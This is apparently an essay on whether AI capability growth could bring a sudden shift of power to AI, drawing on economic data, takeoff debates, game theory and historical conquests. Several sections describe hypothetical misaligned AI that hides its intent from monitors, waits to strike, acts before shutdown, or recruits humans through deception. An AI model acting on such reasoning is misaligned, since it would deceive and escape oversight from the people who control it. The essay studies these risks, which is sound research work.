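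AI is a large industry but a small share of the economy. The two companies' revenue is a little over 0.1% of world output, which is roughly $120 trillion a year. You and Bye cite an estimate that the whole generative AI market was approaching $200 billion by August.

World growth hasn't accelerated. *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (Kurtenbach, 2026) reports that the IMF expects the world economy to grow 3.1% in 2026, down from 3.5% in 2025, and then 3.4% in 2027. A sharp rise in oil prices accounts for some of the weakness, and IMF economists think the AI boom is offsetting part of the damage. Growth would probably be higher without the oil shock, but there is no sign of the 19% a year needed for the economy to double in four years.

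American productivity figures are more encouraging, though AI's contribution is unclear. Output per hour rose at an annual rate of 3.6% in the third quarter of 2026, but by only 0.3% in manufacturing (Newsroom America, *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026*, 2026). Quarterly figures are volatile, and growth over the year as a whole was lower, at 2.1% (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*). In *A New U.S. Productivity Chapter?*, Çakır Melek and Miller (2026) find that productivity has risen well above its pre-pandemic trend since late 2022, but that a few industries account for most of the gains. They also find that industries using more AI tended to improve faster, but that AI adoption explains little of the overall change. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) think the pickup mostly reflects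 factors that predate the spread of generative AI. They completed most of their analysis in June, so it largely excludes the second half of the year.

The best evidence of an effect on productivity comes from the information sector, which includes software and media and is where one would expect AI to help first. FRED Blog's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector?* (2026) reports that since generative AI arrived, the sector's productivity has grown much faster than both its usual rate and that of the whole economy. But Soto and colleagues found no clear break from earlier trends when they compared broader groups of industries with high, medium and low exposure to AI. Productivity does seem to grow faster in exposed industries, but it may have done so without AI.

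Surveys suggest why the overall effect is small. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. In 69% of their companies, people were actively using AI, but the executives themselves used it for an average of only an hour and a half a week. Nine in ten reported no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years. The executives surveyed predicted that over the next three years AI would raise productivity by 1.4% and cut employment by 0.7%. That productivity gain is a little under half a percentage point a year, close to Cowen's guess for growth.

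The survey came out early in 2026, before most of that year's advances, but later research describes a similar pattern. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) finds that workers use generative AI across many occupations and tasks, but in most of them fewer than half of the workers use it. *AI, Productivity, and Work* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) surveyed American executives, who reported larger productivity gains than the measured ones. The executives may be overly optimistic because they recently bought the technology, or the gains may be real but not yet reflected in the statistics.

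The labour market has changed little overall. Carollo and colleagues see some effects on people early in their careers and in a few narrow occupations, and expect most of the transition to come later. Soto and colleagues cite early evidence that companies are hiring fewer young workers rather than laying people off. A drop in hiring would be easy to miss, because companies don't announce that they have decided not to advertise a job.

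So far, AI's largest visible effect on growth has come from investment in building it. Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, estimates that this investment added 1.3 percentage points to U.S. growth (EconoTimes, 2026). That would be a big contribution, given that the IMF expects the American economy to grow by 2.3% in 2026. But the contribution is hard to measure because the United States imports much of the equipment, and Soto and colleagues find that those imports offset much of the investment in some quarters.

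This spending is a different kind of warning from the one in premise 3. Anthropic alone has $900.9 billion in purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing capacity and related infrastructure, according to EconoTimes. That is eleven times its yearly revenue at the October rate. Investors are paying for AI's expected abilities before those abilities have transformed anything, so the construction boom could alert people even if productivity statistics didn't. But the boom also creates more work for electricians, builders and chipmakers, so it shows that AI is growing without showing that AI is becoming less dependent on humans.

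The evidence for premise 2 is similarly mixed. Companies do sell weaker systems before stronger ones, and very many people use them. But Parekh writes that insiders at Anthropic and OpenAI fear what their own unreleased models can do, and that these insiders have far more computing power than everyone else. If the most advanced use of AI happens inside the companies that build it, an economy-wide survey would miss it.

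### What AI's revenue can tell us

AI's small share of output is weak evidence against a takeoff, because in the simple model that share stays small until very late. Today's revenue is a crude measure of AI's output. If it triples every year from now on, the first one-year doubling of world output starts in about six years. If it grows tenfold every year, the doubling starts in about two. AI's share today is the same in both cases, so only its growth rate distinguishes them.

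That rate is well above the dividing line of a little over threefold a year, so if it lasted, takeoff would be fast by the four-year test. Revenue grew fivefold in the first ten or eleven months of 2026. If it kept growing fivefold a year, the first one-year doubling of world output would start in about three and a half years, when AI produced a quarter of that output. In the four years before that, output would have grown by only about a third, not counting growth in what people produce. People would see AI's revenue soar, but the rest of the economy might look fairly normal for most of that time.

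There are good reasons not to treat this as a forecast. You and Bye point out that technology companies usually grow more slowly as they get bigger, and that the surge in 2026 may have come from coding agents crossing a threshold of usefulness. Anthropic's revenue run rate more than tripled in the first three months of 2026, but grew by only about 25% in the three months to the end of October. Some of the growth comes from new capabilities and some from customers catching up with existing ones, and the second kind can't continue for long without further progress.

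Revenue is also an imperfect measure of output. It leaves out the value people get from free chatbots, and it includes money that AI companies pass on to chipmakers and electricity producers. Research done by an AI company's own systems brings in no revenue until it leads to a product. Christiano thought some measures of output would show a fast takeoff and others a slow one, depending largely on how AI's work on AI research was valued.

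He has also argued that revenue is evidence about the speed of takeoff. In 2023, when he guessed that general AI systems earned about $1 billion a year, he imagined someone who expected a fast takeoff and thought AI's yearly revenue before explosive growth could peak anywhere from $10 million to $10 trillion. If the peak was equally likely to fall in each tenfold step of that range, every step that AI passed without a takeoff should count in favour of the slow view. At $150 billion, AI has passed about 70% of those steps, which by this reasoning should have more than tripled the odds of a slow takeoff.

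A critic answered that this gives the slow view credit for an easy prediction. Translation alone was reportedly a $60 billion industry, and everyone had known for decades that software could do some of it. A believer in fast takeoff could have expected ordinary AI to earn billions while doubting that it would earn tens of trillions. The objection seems right about the first few billion dollars, but less so about $150 billion, much of which comes from AI that writes software. The evidence does suggest that weaker AI is very useful, which was the first part of Christiano's case.

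Weaker AI may not have time to transform the economy. Christiano allowed that someone could consistently expect a fast takeoff if they thought the most powerful AI was coming very soon, because revenue couldn't grow quickly enough to become large first. His own forecast now gives superintelligence perhaps a one-third chance of arriving within a year, and the same reasoning applies to that case. If AI revenue grew tenfold in that year, it would reach about $1.5 trillion, only a little more than 1% of world output. If superintelligence took six years instead and revenue tripled every year, AI would by then earn almost as much as the whole world produces today. Capability could rise smoothly in either case, but premise 3 would be true only in the second.

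## Can steady growth in capability bring a sudden change in power?

The first premise of the hopeful argument is that AI capability, meaning what AI can do, rises without jumps. A takeover depends on AI's strategic position, which is what it could achieve against people trying to stop it. That position can change abruptly even if capability doesn't. For example, a chess player who improves a little every month may lose to the same opponent for years and then start winning most of their games.

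In his 2021 debate with Christiano, Yudkowsky accepted that one can always find something continuous in a technology's history, but denied that the technology's effects on the world must also be continuous.

### Crossing a threshold

One of his examples comes from nuclear physics. When an atom splits, it releases neutrons that can split more atoms. The multiplication factor is the number of neutrons in each generation divided by the number in the generation before. A reactor that starts with 1,000 neutrons will almost certainly have none left after 10,000 generations if the factor is 0.999, but will have about 22 million if the factor is 1.001.

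Yudkowsky argued against Christiano's prediction that AI would be mediocre at improving AI before it was great at it. Suppose each improvement an AI makes to itself leads, on average, to slightly less than one further improvement. The process soon dies out, and the AI looks like a moderately useful research tool. An almost identical AI could average slightly more than one, in which case the process keeps growing.

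But the reactor example also fits Christiano's prediction, because growth is slow just above the threshold. The number of neutrons takes about 700 generations to double at a factor of 1.001 and about seven at 1.1. Christiano argued that if an AI could improve itself explosively in a day, a system built years earlier could have done it in a month, so the earlier system would have taken off first.

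When Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky continued the discussion a week later, Christiano guessed that the time an AI would need to take off was halving every year. At that rate, an AI that needed two years would arrive about 13 years before one that needed two hours. Yudkowsky agreed that the slower one would come first, but not that it would come so much earlier. Cotra suggested that they disagreed about the first AI able to take off at all, since a weak enough AI never would, however long it ran. Yudkowsky expected that first AI to take off quickly, while Christiano expected it to take a long time and later AIs to take less.

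The reactor example shows that a smooth input can have a sharp output, but it doesn't settle the argument, because the sharpness depends on how quickly the input passes the threshold. People have time to react if the factor rises from 0.999 to 1.001 over a year, but not if somebody adds a missing component and it jumps from 0.9 to 2.

Even a continuous takeoff could end quickly. Christiano imagined AI's output doubling in a year while people did the research, then in six months once AI took over the research, then in three months. If each doubling takes half as long as the one before, all the doublings after the first fit into a single year. In the most extreme scenario he found plausible, though unlikely, this happens before AI has had any effect on the physical economy. That seems more likely now that AI has begun to speed up AI research while the world economy grows at an ordinary rate.

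Yudkowsky also argued that a technology may have to be nearly complete before it has much effect. He considered a car that can handle 99% of road situations to have almost no economic value, because it still needs a driver. He also could not think of any company that came before Amazon, had 95% of Jeff Bezos's ideas, and was now worth a tenth as much as Amazon.

Christiano replied that important technologies usually start out bad and improve as people invest in them. The Wright brothers' aeroplane, for example, had to get much better before it mattered. He regarded the atomic bomb as the most extreme plausible case, and even the bomb took years of work and tens of billions of dollars, in a country that accounted for about 35% of the world's munitions spending. This is a good reason to doubt that a few people with a clever idea could suddenly overpower everyone. It gives less reason to doubt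 that a company like Anthropic could, because Anthropic has already committed to spending far more than the bomb cost.

### Waiting for the right moment

An AI's behaviour could also change suddenly while its abilities grew steadily. Yudkowsky compared a misaligned AI that could hide 95% of what its actions meant with one that could hide everything. The first would do nothing suspicious, to avoid being caught by its operators, while the second would strike.

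Steady growth in capability can bring a sudden change in power if an AI waits to act until its chance of success is high enough. Suppose an AI would control everything if it succeeded, but people would shut it down for good if it failed. If it believes that waiting for a better opportunity will eventually give it a 90% chance of success, it should wait while its current chance is below 90% and attack once its chance is higher. That chance might rise from 20% to 89% over several years without changing what the AI does, so anyone who watched only its behaviour would see a reliable assistant until the attack.

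A small improvement in concealment can greatly improve an AI's chances of completing a plan unnoticed. If a plan has 20 steps, and each step independently has a 95% chance of going unnoticed, the whole plan has only a 36% chance. If the chance per step is 99.5%, the chance for the whole plan is 90%. Partial concealment is therefore much less useful than it sounds, and an AI that understood this would have a strong reason to wait until it could hide better. This calculation doesn't show whether an AI could hide this well from the people monitoring it.

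Yudkowsky drew a comparison with the attacks of 11 September 2001, which happened without anyone first flying a small plane into a building and killing 100 people. Attackers choose when to act and on what scale, and they may have good reasons not to give a smaller demonstration first.

### When a small lead decides a contest

Steady growth can also bring sudden victory without any secrecy. Economists describe many kinds of competition with a formula called a contest function. One common version is

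*p* = *r*^*m* / (*r*^*m* + 1)

Here *p* is the AI's chance of winning and *r* is its strength divided by the strength of its opponents. The exponent *m* measures how decisive a difference in strength is. When the two sides are equally strong, each has a 50% chance whatever *m* is. If one side is twice as strong as the other, it wins two times in three when *m* is 1, and 999 times in 1,000 when *m* is 10.

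Suppose the AI's relative strength grows by 25% a year. It then rises from 0.8 to 1.25 in two years.

| Time | Relative strength | Chance of winning if *m* = 1 | Chance of winning if *m* = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 years before equality | 0.41 | 29% | 0.01% |
| 2 years before | 0.64 | 39% | 1% |
| 1 year before | 0.80 | 44% | 10% |
| Equality | 1.00 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 year after | 1.25 | 56% | 90% |
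| 2 years after | 1.56 | 61% | 99% |
| 4 years after | 2.44 | 71% | 99.99% |

Strength grows at the same rate in both cases. When *m* is 1, the balance of power shifts slowly for as long as the growth lasts, but when *m* is 10, nearly all of the change happens within about two years. Close to equality, a 1% gain in relative strength raises the chance of winning by about *m*/4 percentage points, which is 0.25 points when *m* is 1 and 2.5 points when *m* is 10.

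In board games, too, steady gains in strength can turn a likely loser into a likely winner within a few years. Elo ratings measure players' strength, and a 400-point lead gives a player roughly a 90% chance of winning. Christiano estimated that Go programs had been gaining about 200 points a year before the AI company DeepMind took up the game. At that rate, a program would need about four years to go from losing nine games in ten against a given player to winning nine in ten. By DeepMind's figures, its program AlphaZero was about 3,200 points stronger than the best program of around five years earlier. At that average pace, the same reversal would take about 15 months. Christiano thought the figures were somewhat overstated, but his best guess was still that AlphaZero was about ten years ahead of the trend. He attributed this partly to how little anyone had spent on Go before.

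In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Kokotajlo (2019) applied Elo ratings to countries and guessed that Germany in 1939 was about 400 points stronger than Poland. He also gave examples of new weapons that made small technological leads decisive. By his account, for instance, a single iron-hulled steamship in 1860 could defeat all the ships of the best 1850 fleets together.

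Nobody knows what *m* would be in a struggle between AI and people. It would probably be high if the first successful cyberattack disabled the defender, and low in competition for customers, where a slightly better product wins some sales without destroying its rivals. The formula also reduces strength to a single number, although an AI might be far ahead at hacking and far behind at guarding a power station. But the formula does show that we can't predict how fast power will shift just from how fast AI is improving.

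### Bargaining while power shifts

If power is shifting towards AI, humans and AI might still come to terms without a fight. *Rationalist explanations for war* (Fearon, 1995), a political science paper on wars between countries, showed that under very broad conditions there is a settlement both sides would prefer to fighting.

Suppose two sides are dividing some territory, each has a 50% chance of winning a war, and the war would destroy a fifth of the territory's value. Each side can expect to get half of the remaining 80%, or 40%, by fighting. Any division that gives each more than 40% is therefore better for both. Fearon's two main explanations for why wars happen anyway are that the sides may have private information and reasons to misrepresent it, and that they may be unable to make promises the other side can trust.

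Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, found that untrustworthy promises lead to war when the distribution of power shifts far and fast. This can happen even if both sides know everything about each other. The table above gives a numerical example.

Suppose people and a group of AIs are dividing resources worth 1 now and another 1 in two years. A war now would destroy a fifth of both and give the winner the rest. The AIs have a 10% chance of winning now and will have a 90% chance in two years, as in the abrupt case. If people fight now, they can expect 0.9 × 0.8 × 2 = 1.44. If they wait, the AIs might let them keep everything now, but in two years the AIs could expect 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 from a war and would accept no less. People would get at most 1 + 0.28 = 1.28 by waiting, so they do better to fight now.

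Both sides would prefer to avoid war through a deal in which people keep everything now and half of the resources in two years. That would give people 1.5 and the AIs 0.5, whereas the AIs can expect only 0.16 from a war today. But by then the AIs would be strong enough to demand 0.72, and they have no way to make people believe that they would settle for less.

In the gradual case, people's chance of winning falls only from 56% to 44%. Their expected payoff from fighting now is about 0.89, and they could get up to 1.56 by waiting, so peace is possible. The AIs' strength grows as fast as in the earlier case. Steady growth is therefore more likely to cause sudden conflict when contests are decisive, because the odds then change too quickly for the two sides to adjust.

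In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (2025), Goldstein applies this theory to AI. He considers large power shifts likely because new abilities can appear suddenly and AI could improve itself. He also points out that some compromises would change the balance of power. If people gave up the ability to switch AIs off in exchange for a promise of good behaviour, they would lose their best means of enforcing that promise. Allowing AIs to improve themselves a little would make them slightly stronger in the next negotiation.

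Goldstein mentions later work by Fearon suggesting that rational opponents can keep bargaining if power shifts continuously. This makes war less likely, but people would have to concede a little more in every round and could lose control peacefully and visibly.

It is also unclear who would start a conflict. Monteiro and Debs (2018), in *An Economic Theory of War*, note that in Fearon's and Powell's models the rising side wants peace because it will be stronger later. Yudkowsky's patient AI behaves the same way. People might therefore make the first sudden move, perhaps by shutting down data centres while they still could. Goldstein's precedents for such a move include Israel's 1981 attack on an Iraqi nuclear reactor, which aimed to stop Iraq from developing nuclear weapons. But he adds that the rising side might foresee such an attack and strike first. Monteiro and Debs give Germany and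 Japan in the Second World War as examples of rising powers that didn't wait.

Better information might not prevent a conflict either. Powell argues that Britain went to war in 1939 after it became more confident about what Hitler wanted and decided not to grant it. People who learned that a powerful AI was badly misaligned might likewise become more willing to accept heavy losses to stop it. Countries could also fight each other over AI. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* argues that there is a significant risk of pre-emptive war as one country gets close to building superintelligence.

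These models treat "AI" and "humanity" each as a single decision-maker, although neither may be united enough to negotiate or fight as one. Goldstein also limits his analysis to AIs roughly as powerful as people, because far more powerful AIs would have no need to bargain with us. And AIs might be able to make more credible promises than governments can. Center on Long-Term Risk's *A high-level model of AI bargaining* suggests, for example, that tools for inspecting an AI's inner workings could let others verify its commitments. Such verification would remove the obstacle in the example above, but only if the tools were reliable enough for people to trust them with their future.

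### Can one project pull ahead?

Relative strength depends on whether others keep up, and Christiano expected the leader's rivals to do so. Kokotajlo argued in 2019 that even a slow takeoff could give one project, or the AI it had built, a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a large enough lead to take over the world. He put the chance above 30%.

Kokotajlo started from Christiano's own description of the future as the Industrial Revolution, but 10 to 100 times faster. He thought that a country 30 years ahead of everyone else during the Industrial Revolution could have conquered the world. If progress is 10 times faster, a three-year lead should be enough, and if it is 100 times faster, about four months should be enough. Technology companies often have leads of that size.

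The leading project wouldn't have to innovate faster than everyone else combined, because it could use all the ideas others published and add its own secret ones. Secrets do leak, but leaks don't always help rivals quickly. The Soviet Union had spies in the Manhattan Project but still tested its first bomb four years after the United States did.

Kokotajlo later wrote in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* that he had made a serious mistake in this argument by confusing leads in ideas with leads in time. A company that is three years ahead today has three years' worth of ideas that its rivals lack. If everybody starts innovating ten times faster, the rivals can catch up on those ideas in about four months. To stay three years ahead, the company would need a lead of 30 years' worth of ideas at today's pace.

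He compared two projects to identical cars joining a motorway three seconds apart. If each project relies only on its own ideas, the distance between the cars grows as they accelerate, but they stay three seconds apart. But if 90% of the leader's new ideas come from public research, it is as though a strong wind were pushing both cars, and the gap in time becomes much shorter.

The size of the leader's advantage therefore depends on how much progress happens in private. AI companies now use their own unreleased models to do AI research, so the share of progress available to their competitors is probably smaller than when Kokotajlo wrote. Even after correcting his mistake, he thought a single company would probably gain a decisive advantage if it did 30% of the strategically important research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years.

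Christiano accepted that a major power could pull ahead and win a war easily, but not that a company could. Kokotajlo answered that he was imagining a company that was taken over by its own AIs and then took over the US government through lobbying, activism and perhaps some dirty tricks, not one that went to war with it. Small groups have often gained control of large institutions, and a company that did this could take power without ever becoming as strong as the country it came to control.

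### When many systems fail together

In Christiano's *What failure looks like*, companies and governments gradually hand over decisions to AI systems that are very good at improving whatever their owners can measure. No single project has to pull ahead. The police bring down complaints and reported crime, partly by hiding their own failures. Investors own ever more valuable companies, but AI advisers mislead them about what their money is achieving. People notice some of these problems and fix them, until the system becomes too complicated for them to understand.

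Christiano, in *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, describes one reason steady growth in capability could bring a sudden change in power. Today, someone who deploys an AI system often has to understand the work it will do. If AI takes over deploying AI, fewer people will need that understanding.

People could lose control this way without any dramatic event, but Christiano also described a sudden ending. Training might produce some AI systems that seek influence for its own sake. At first these systems gain influence by being useful and looking harmless, because people can still replace them. Eventually people rely on so much automation that they couldn't recover if many systems failed at once. The influence-seeking systems then have more to gain from a strong position after a breakdown than from continuing to behave well.

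The breakdown might begin during a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack. A few systems would stop working as intended, creating conditions that are new to other systems, which would then begin to fail too. The breakdown might also involve no visible destruction. A general could find that the machines ignored an order, and that the machines sent to deal with the problem ignored orders as well.

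Christiano uses the term "correlated automation failure" for many automated systems failing together. Suppose a country relies on 1,000 automated systems, and each has a 1% chance of failing in any year. If they fail independently, about ten fail every year and people get used to repairing them. If they all share a hidden flaw and fail together, there is a 1% chance each year that all 1,000 fail, and otherwise none do. The average number of failures is the same, but people could go a decade without trouble and have little idea of the danger.

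The same problem affects safety measures. Dung and Mai examine the strategy of using several layers of protection, so that if one fails another may still work. Its success depends on how correlated the failures are. For example, three safeguards that each miss 10% of dangerous actions will together miss only one in 1,000 if their mistakes are independent, but still 10% if they all miss the same actions.

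Kokotajlo came to think a version of this story was the most plausible route to disaster, and described it as AI systems launching a coup. The story is difficult for the hopeful argument because in it AI transforms the economy first, as premises 2 and 3 require. People would see the handover, since they would be installing the systems and relying on them, but they would find it much harder to tell when they could no longer recover. Christiano also warned that if people are good at correcting small failures, they may not have any medium-sized failures to alarm them before a large one.

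### Why the change might still be gradual

The patient AI in Yudkowsky's argument may be unusual. Waiting makes sense only if an AI has long-term goals and expects its chances to improve. An AI that expects its developer to replace it next month with a successor that has different goals loses little by acting now. It might try to escape or seize resources even with a 5% chance of success. Other AIs might misjudge their abilities or the people watching them. With many AI systems in use, some would probably act too early, and their failures would show people what stronger systems might do.

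How useful these failures would be depends on what people learned from them. If developers only removed the AIs that misbehaved openly, the remaining ones might include some that were better at appearing trustworthy. Developers would be in a much better position if they found out why an AI had misbehaved and could test other systems for the same problem.

People would also be getting stronger. In the contest function, *r* measures the AI's strength relative to its opponents, who would have AI too. If the systems defending power grids and banks improve as quickly as the ones that might attack them, rapid progress need not change the odds. Countries that were falling behind could also pool their efforts, though Kokotajlo doubted that such coalitions would work well for AI research, because the research depends heavily on a few talented people talking face to face. The greater difficulty is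 that the defenders' AI has to be on their side. Ten rival systems offer protection if they have different flaws, but much less if they were all trained in similar ways and share the same misaligned goals.

Contests may also be less decisive than people fear. Yudkowsky himself remarked that the atomic bomb arguably didn't change the outcome of the Second World War. During the Industrial Revolution, as Kokotajlo acknowledged, several powerful countries were always near the front, and they kept each other in check. To take over the world, an AI would presumably have to win in many areas and against many opponents.

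But needing several victories may only delay a sudden change. Suppose an AI starts out as strong as its opponents, its relative strength grows by 25% a year, and it must win ten separate contests. If *m* is 10 in each contest, its chance of winning them all rises from about 0.1% at the start to 36% after one year and 89% after two. If *m* is 1, its chance is still only about 3% after four years, when it is 2.44 times as strong as its opponents. How suddenly power changes therefore depends more on whether a small advantage settles each contest than on how many contests there are.

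An AI that did become much stronger than people might not use its power all at once. Thompson (2025), in *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, argues that under "surprisingly weak conditions" even a greedy superintelligence would refrain from taking everything. Thompson draws on the economics of human rulers. Rulers who expect to collect taxes for decades benefit if their subjects prosper, rulers whose subjects can leave have to compete for them, and rulers who want to borrow need a reputation for repaying. These incentives could soften a change in power, but they wouldn't prevent one. The AI would also benefit from people's prosperity only as long as they produced something it wanted.

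## Could AI take power while it still needs people?

AI could probably take power while it still needs people. Premise 4 of the hopeful argument, that AI can't take over until it no longer needs people, doesn't distinguish between outliving people and ruling them. An AI would have to replace everyone who mines its metals, makes its chips and runs its power stations in order to outlive people, but to rule them it would need most of those workers to keep going to work and nobody to be able to overrule it.

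People currently supply AI with labour, know-how and permission. An AI that took over would no longer need permission, but it could still need human labour and know-how for decades. Premise 4 is therefore fairly strong if "takeover" means human extinction and much weaker if it means humans losing power.

### Why killing everyone might doom an AI

Yudkowsky wrote in 2022 that losing a conflict with a very powerful AI would look at least as deadly as everyone on Earth dropping dead in the same second. In a response for AI Impacts, Jeffrey Heninger argued that both sides can lose a conflict, and that an AI which killed everyone today would doom itself.

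An AI might work out for itself how to run power stations and chip factories, but Heninger thought it would have to practise before it could be confident of succeeding. Good robots wouldn't remove the need to practise, just as having hands doesn't teach a person to make chips. The AI could practise first, but it would be much easier for people to notice an AI making chips or running its own grid than one lying about its goals.

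An AI might also force or persuade skilled workers to keep everything running until it could replace them. Heninger accepted this but thought it would be hard, because the AI would need the cooperation of particular people all over the world, not a small group of its own choosing. Finally, an AI without long-term goals might not care whether it survived, but Heninger replied that it would also have less reason to seize power. He added that the possibility still deserves attention, because some people kill others and then themselves.

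A commenter on the post objected that Heninger hadn't tried to solve the problem from the AI's point of view, and so had missed obvious ways to make it easier. For example, an AI wouldn't have to practise in secret if companies used it to run their factories, which chipmakers have strong commercial reasons to do. People would see it practising but might regard this as good business.

Yudkowsky agrees with Heninger about the order of events. He has written that an AI would need its own manufacturing before it had any reason to kill the people who keep its computers running. But he expects an AI to get people to build what it needs, perhaps without the rest of the world noticing. He and Heninger disagree mainly about how long this would take and how visible it would be. Both depend partly on how much hardware an AI would need to survive without people.

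An AI's dependence on people also doesn't protect them if the AI makes a mistake. Heninger's post also appeared on the forum LessWrong as *A TAI which kills all humans might also doom itself* ("TAI" means transformative AI). One LessWrong reader imagined an AI that seizes computers and communications without thinking through the consequences, and later needs a repair when nobody is left to make it.

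Heninger's argument is also weaker if waiting is dangerous for the AI. Suppose an AI has a 50% chance of surviving without people today and would have a 95% chance in five years. If it cares about the distant future, it should wait. But if it thinks people are 60% likely to shut it down during those five years, waiting gives it only a 38% chance (0.4 × 0.95). It might do better to take control now and leave people alive, because that would end the threat of shutdown and keep the power stations staffed.

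### Ruling people is easier than outliving them

Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the RAND Corporation, led a small team that examined whether AI could cause human extinction. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (2025), he lists four things an AI would need:

- the aim of causing extinction
- control over the physical systems that would create the threat
- the ability to persuade people to help, and to hide what it was doing
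- the ability to carry on without people.

The team concluded that an AI would fail unless it had all four. But an AI that only wanted to rule wouldn't need the first or the last.

*Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*, a reply from the Existential Risk Observatory, similarly argues that people who seize power seldom kill all their subjects. In May 1940, the Netherlands surrendered after the German bombing of Rotterdam killed about 1,150 people, or about one in 8,000 of the country's 9 million inhabitants. Including the more than 2,000 Dutch soldiers who also died in the conquest, the toll was still only about one in 3,000. However, Germany also had a large army in the country, which an AI might not have.

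The reply adds that an AI in control could cause extinction later, over any length of time. For example, it could order people to automate the industries it depended on. In this case, the AI takes power before it becomes independent, which is the reverse of the order in premise 4.

The blog Cold Takes argues that AIs wouldn't have to be cleverer than people to get that much control. It supposes that human-level AI arrives around 2036, and estimates that the computing power used to train it could run several hundred million copies for about a year. That number is roughly 5–10% of the world's working-age population. These AIs could earn money, and could recruit human allies through deception, threats or sincere promises to treat them well once AI was in charge. The allies could own property and rent computers for the AIs, so the authorities might struggle to tell what they were dealing with.

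Cold Takes accepts that people could make a takeover harder by switching off the computers, but doubts that this would be enough if AIs around the world were working together, including the ones people relied on for help. This coordination is a big assumption, which the post makes in order to ask what would happen next and doesn't try to justify. We also can't infer much about physical work from the post's estimate of several hundred million AIs. That many AIs could do a lot of office jobs, but somebody would still have to replace the failed servers.

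### Two rulers who needed their subjects

Small groups have often ruled people they depended on. The Mamluks of Egypt are an unusually close comparison to AI because they began as servants. Mamluks were slave soldiers, and in the 1240s the sultan al-Salih Ayyub bought many of them, mostly Turkic boys and young men from north of the Black Sea. His main regiment had roughly 1,000 men. He trusted them partly because they were outsiders who owed their position to him. He died in 1249, and the next year they killed his son and took over a country of several million people.

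The Mamluks ruled for 267 years without becoming self-sufficient. Egyptian peasants grew their food. A Mamluk's sons generally weren't allowed to become Mamluks, so the regime had to keep buying recruits from abroad. The sultans negotiated with the Byzantine emperor to keep the Bosphorus open because many of the slave ships passed through it. The regime also survived the Black Death, which killed a large part of Egypt's population, and ended only when the Ottomans conquered Egypt in 1517.

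The East India Company, an English trading company, took power in Bengal with even less of its own labour. At the Battle of Plassey in 1757, it had about 3,000 soldiers, some two-thirds of them Indian, while Bengal's ruler had perhaps 50,000. But one of the ruler's commanders, Mir Jafar, had secretly agreed to hold back his troops, and the Company made him the new ruler. In 1765 the Company gained the right to collect taxes from Bengal and its neighbouring provinces, which had perhaps 25 million people. It had about 250 officials there and around 20,000 locally recruited soldiers.

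A ruler can depend on farmers as a group and still let a great many of them die. The East India Company needed Indians to grow the crops, collect the taxes and do most of the fighting, but this didn't make it treat them well. A famine in 1769–70 killed as much as a third of Bengal's population by traditional estimates, though the true number may have been much lower. Warren Hastings, the Company's governor, reported in 1772 that the Company had still collected more tax in 1771 than in 1768.

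These comparisons are imperfect in several ways, some of which should make people more hopeful. The Mamluks could have survived a collapse in trade because they needed little more than food and horses, but an AI that caused one might lose its supply of chips. The rulers of Bengal couldn't switch the Company off, whereas today's data centres have owners who know where they are and could switch them off. We also hear more about the small groups that took over countries than about those that tried and failed.

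AI is also more worrying than the Company because it might need people only until it had enough robots. The Company never had any prospect of replacing the 25 million Indians it governed with more productive labor that needed fewer resources, so it would always need them.

### How many people would an AI need?

Cotra and Lee disagree about how many people a population of AIs in charge would need to sustain itself. Cotra asks about a case with only 1,000 people, who have no special skills and do whatever physical work the AIs tell them to. Lee thinks the number would be in the tens of millions. He argues that if 1,000 human bodies were enough, the AIs could use humanoid robots instead, and could keep repairing and replacing them even if they broke down every week.

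Cotra says she is also imagining millions of robots, with people only filling the gaps, like the workers in a nearly automated factory who pick things up and put them down. Lee still thinks thousands of people would be too few, because the gaps would be all over the world, but he isn't sure whether the AIs would need millions, tens of millions or hundreds of millions. Part of the disagreement is probably about how good the robots would be. Robots that needed human help once an hour would require far more people than robots that needed it once a month.

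Cotra wants to know how many people AI still needs because the number affects how a takeover could happen. Once AI needs only thousands or hundreds of people, she says, a small number of willing defectors or coerced workers could be enough. One thousand people is about one in 8 million people alive today, and an AI with a lot of money could very likely find that many. Needing 40 million people, or about one in 200, sounds much safer.

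But 40 million is only a little over 1% of the world's workers, and the AI might not have to recruit them, because people already do these jobs for wages. A copper miner in Chile usually doesn't know who will use the copper. If an AI took over and the miner still got paid, the miner might well keep working, as most people do after a coup.

An AI would therefore need many workers, but it might need far fewer people who knew they were helping it take power. The East India Company depended on millions of farmers in Bengal, but at Plassey it needed the help of only a few powerful men. The number Cotra wants to track is a good measure of how close AI is to being able to survive without people, but it is less useful for measuring how close AI is to ruling them, unless the workers would stop working once they learned that an AI was in charge.

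Lee hopes people would refuse to take orders from an AI. He doesn't think they would put up with one directing their work through cameras and earpieces, and he may be right. It's less clear that they would refuse if the AI gave its orders through their existing managers.

### What dependence would give people

If an AI still needed people, they could bargain with it by threatening to stop work. How much they could demand would depend on how many would refuse together. Suppose 100,000 people know how to run a country's power stations, and an AI needs 20,000 of them. A strike would stop the power stations only if more than 80,000 people joined. If the AI needed 95,000, a strike by just over 5,000 would be enough. People would therefore have the most bargaining power in jobs where nearly everyone with the right skills is already at work, and the least where an AI could easily find substitutes.

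The Company's history shows that a refusal can achieve a lot and still fail. In 1857 most of the Indian soldiers in its Bengal army rebelled, and the Company lost control of much of northern India for some months. But its other two Indian armies mostly remained loyal, many Sikhs and Gurkhas fought on the British side, and more troops arrived from Britain. Although the British depended on Indian soldiers, they could defeat the rebellion with only some of them. The British government took over from the Company in 1858, and British rule lasted another 89 years.

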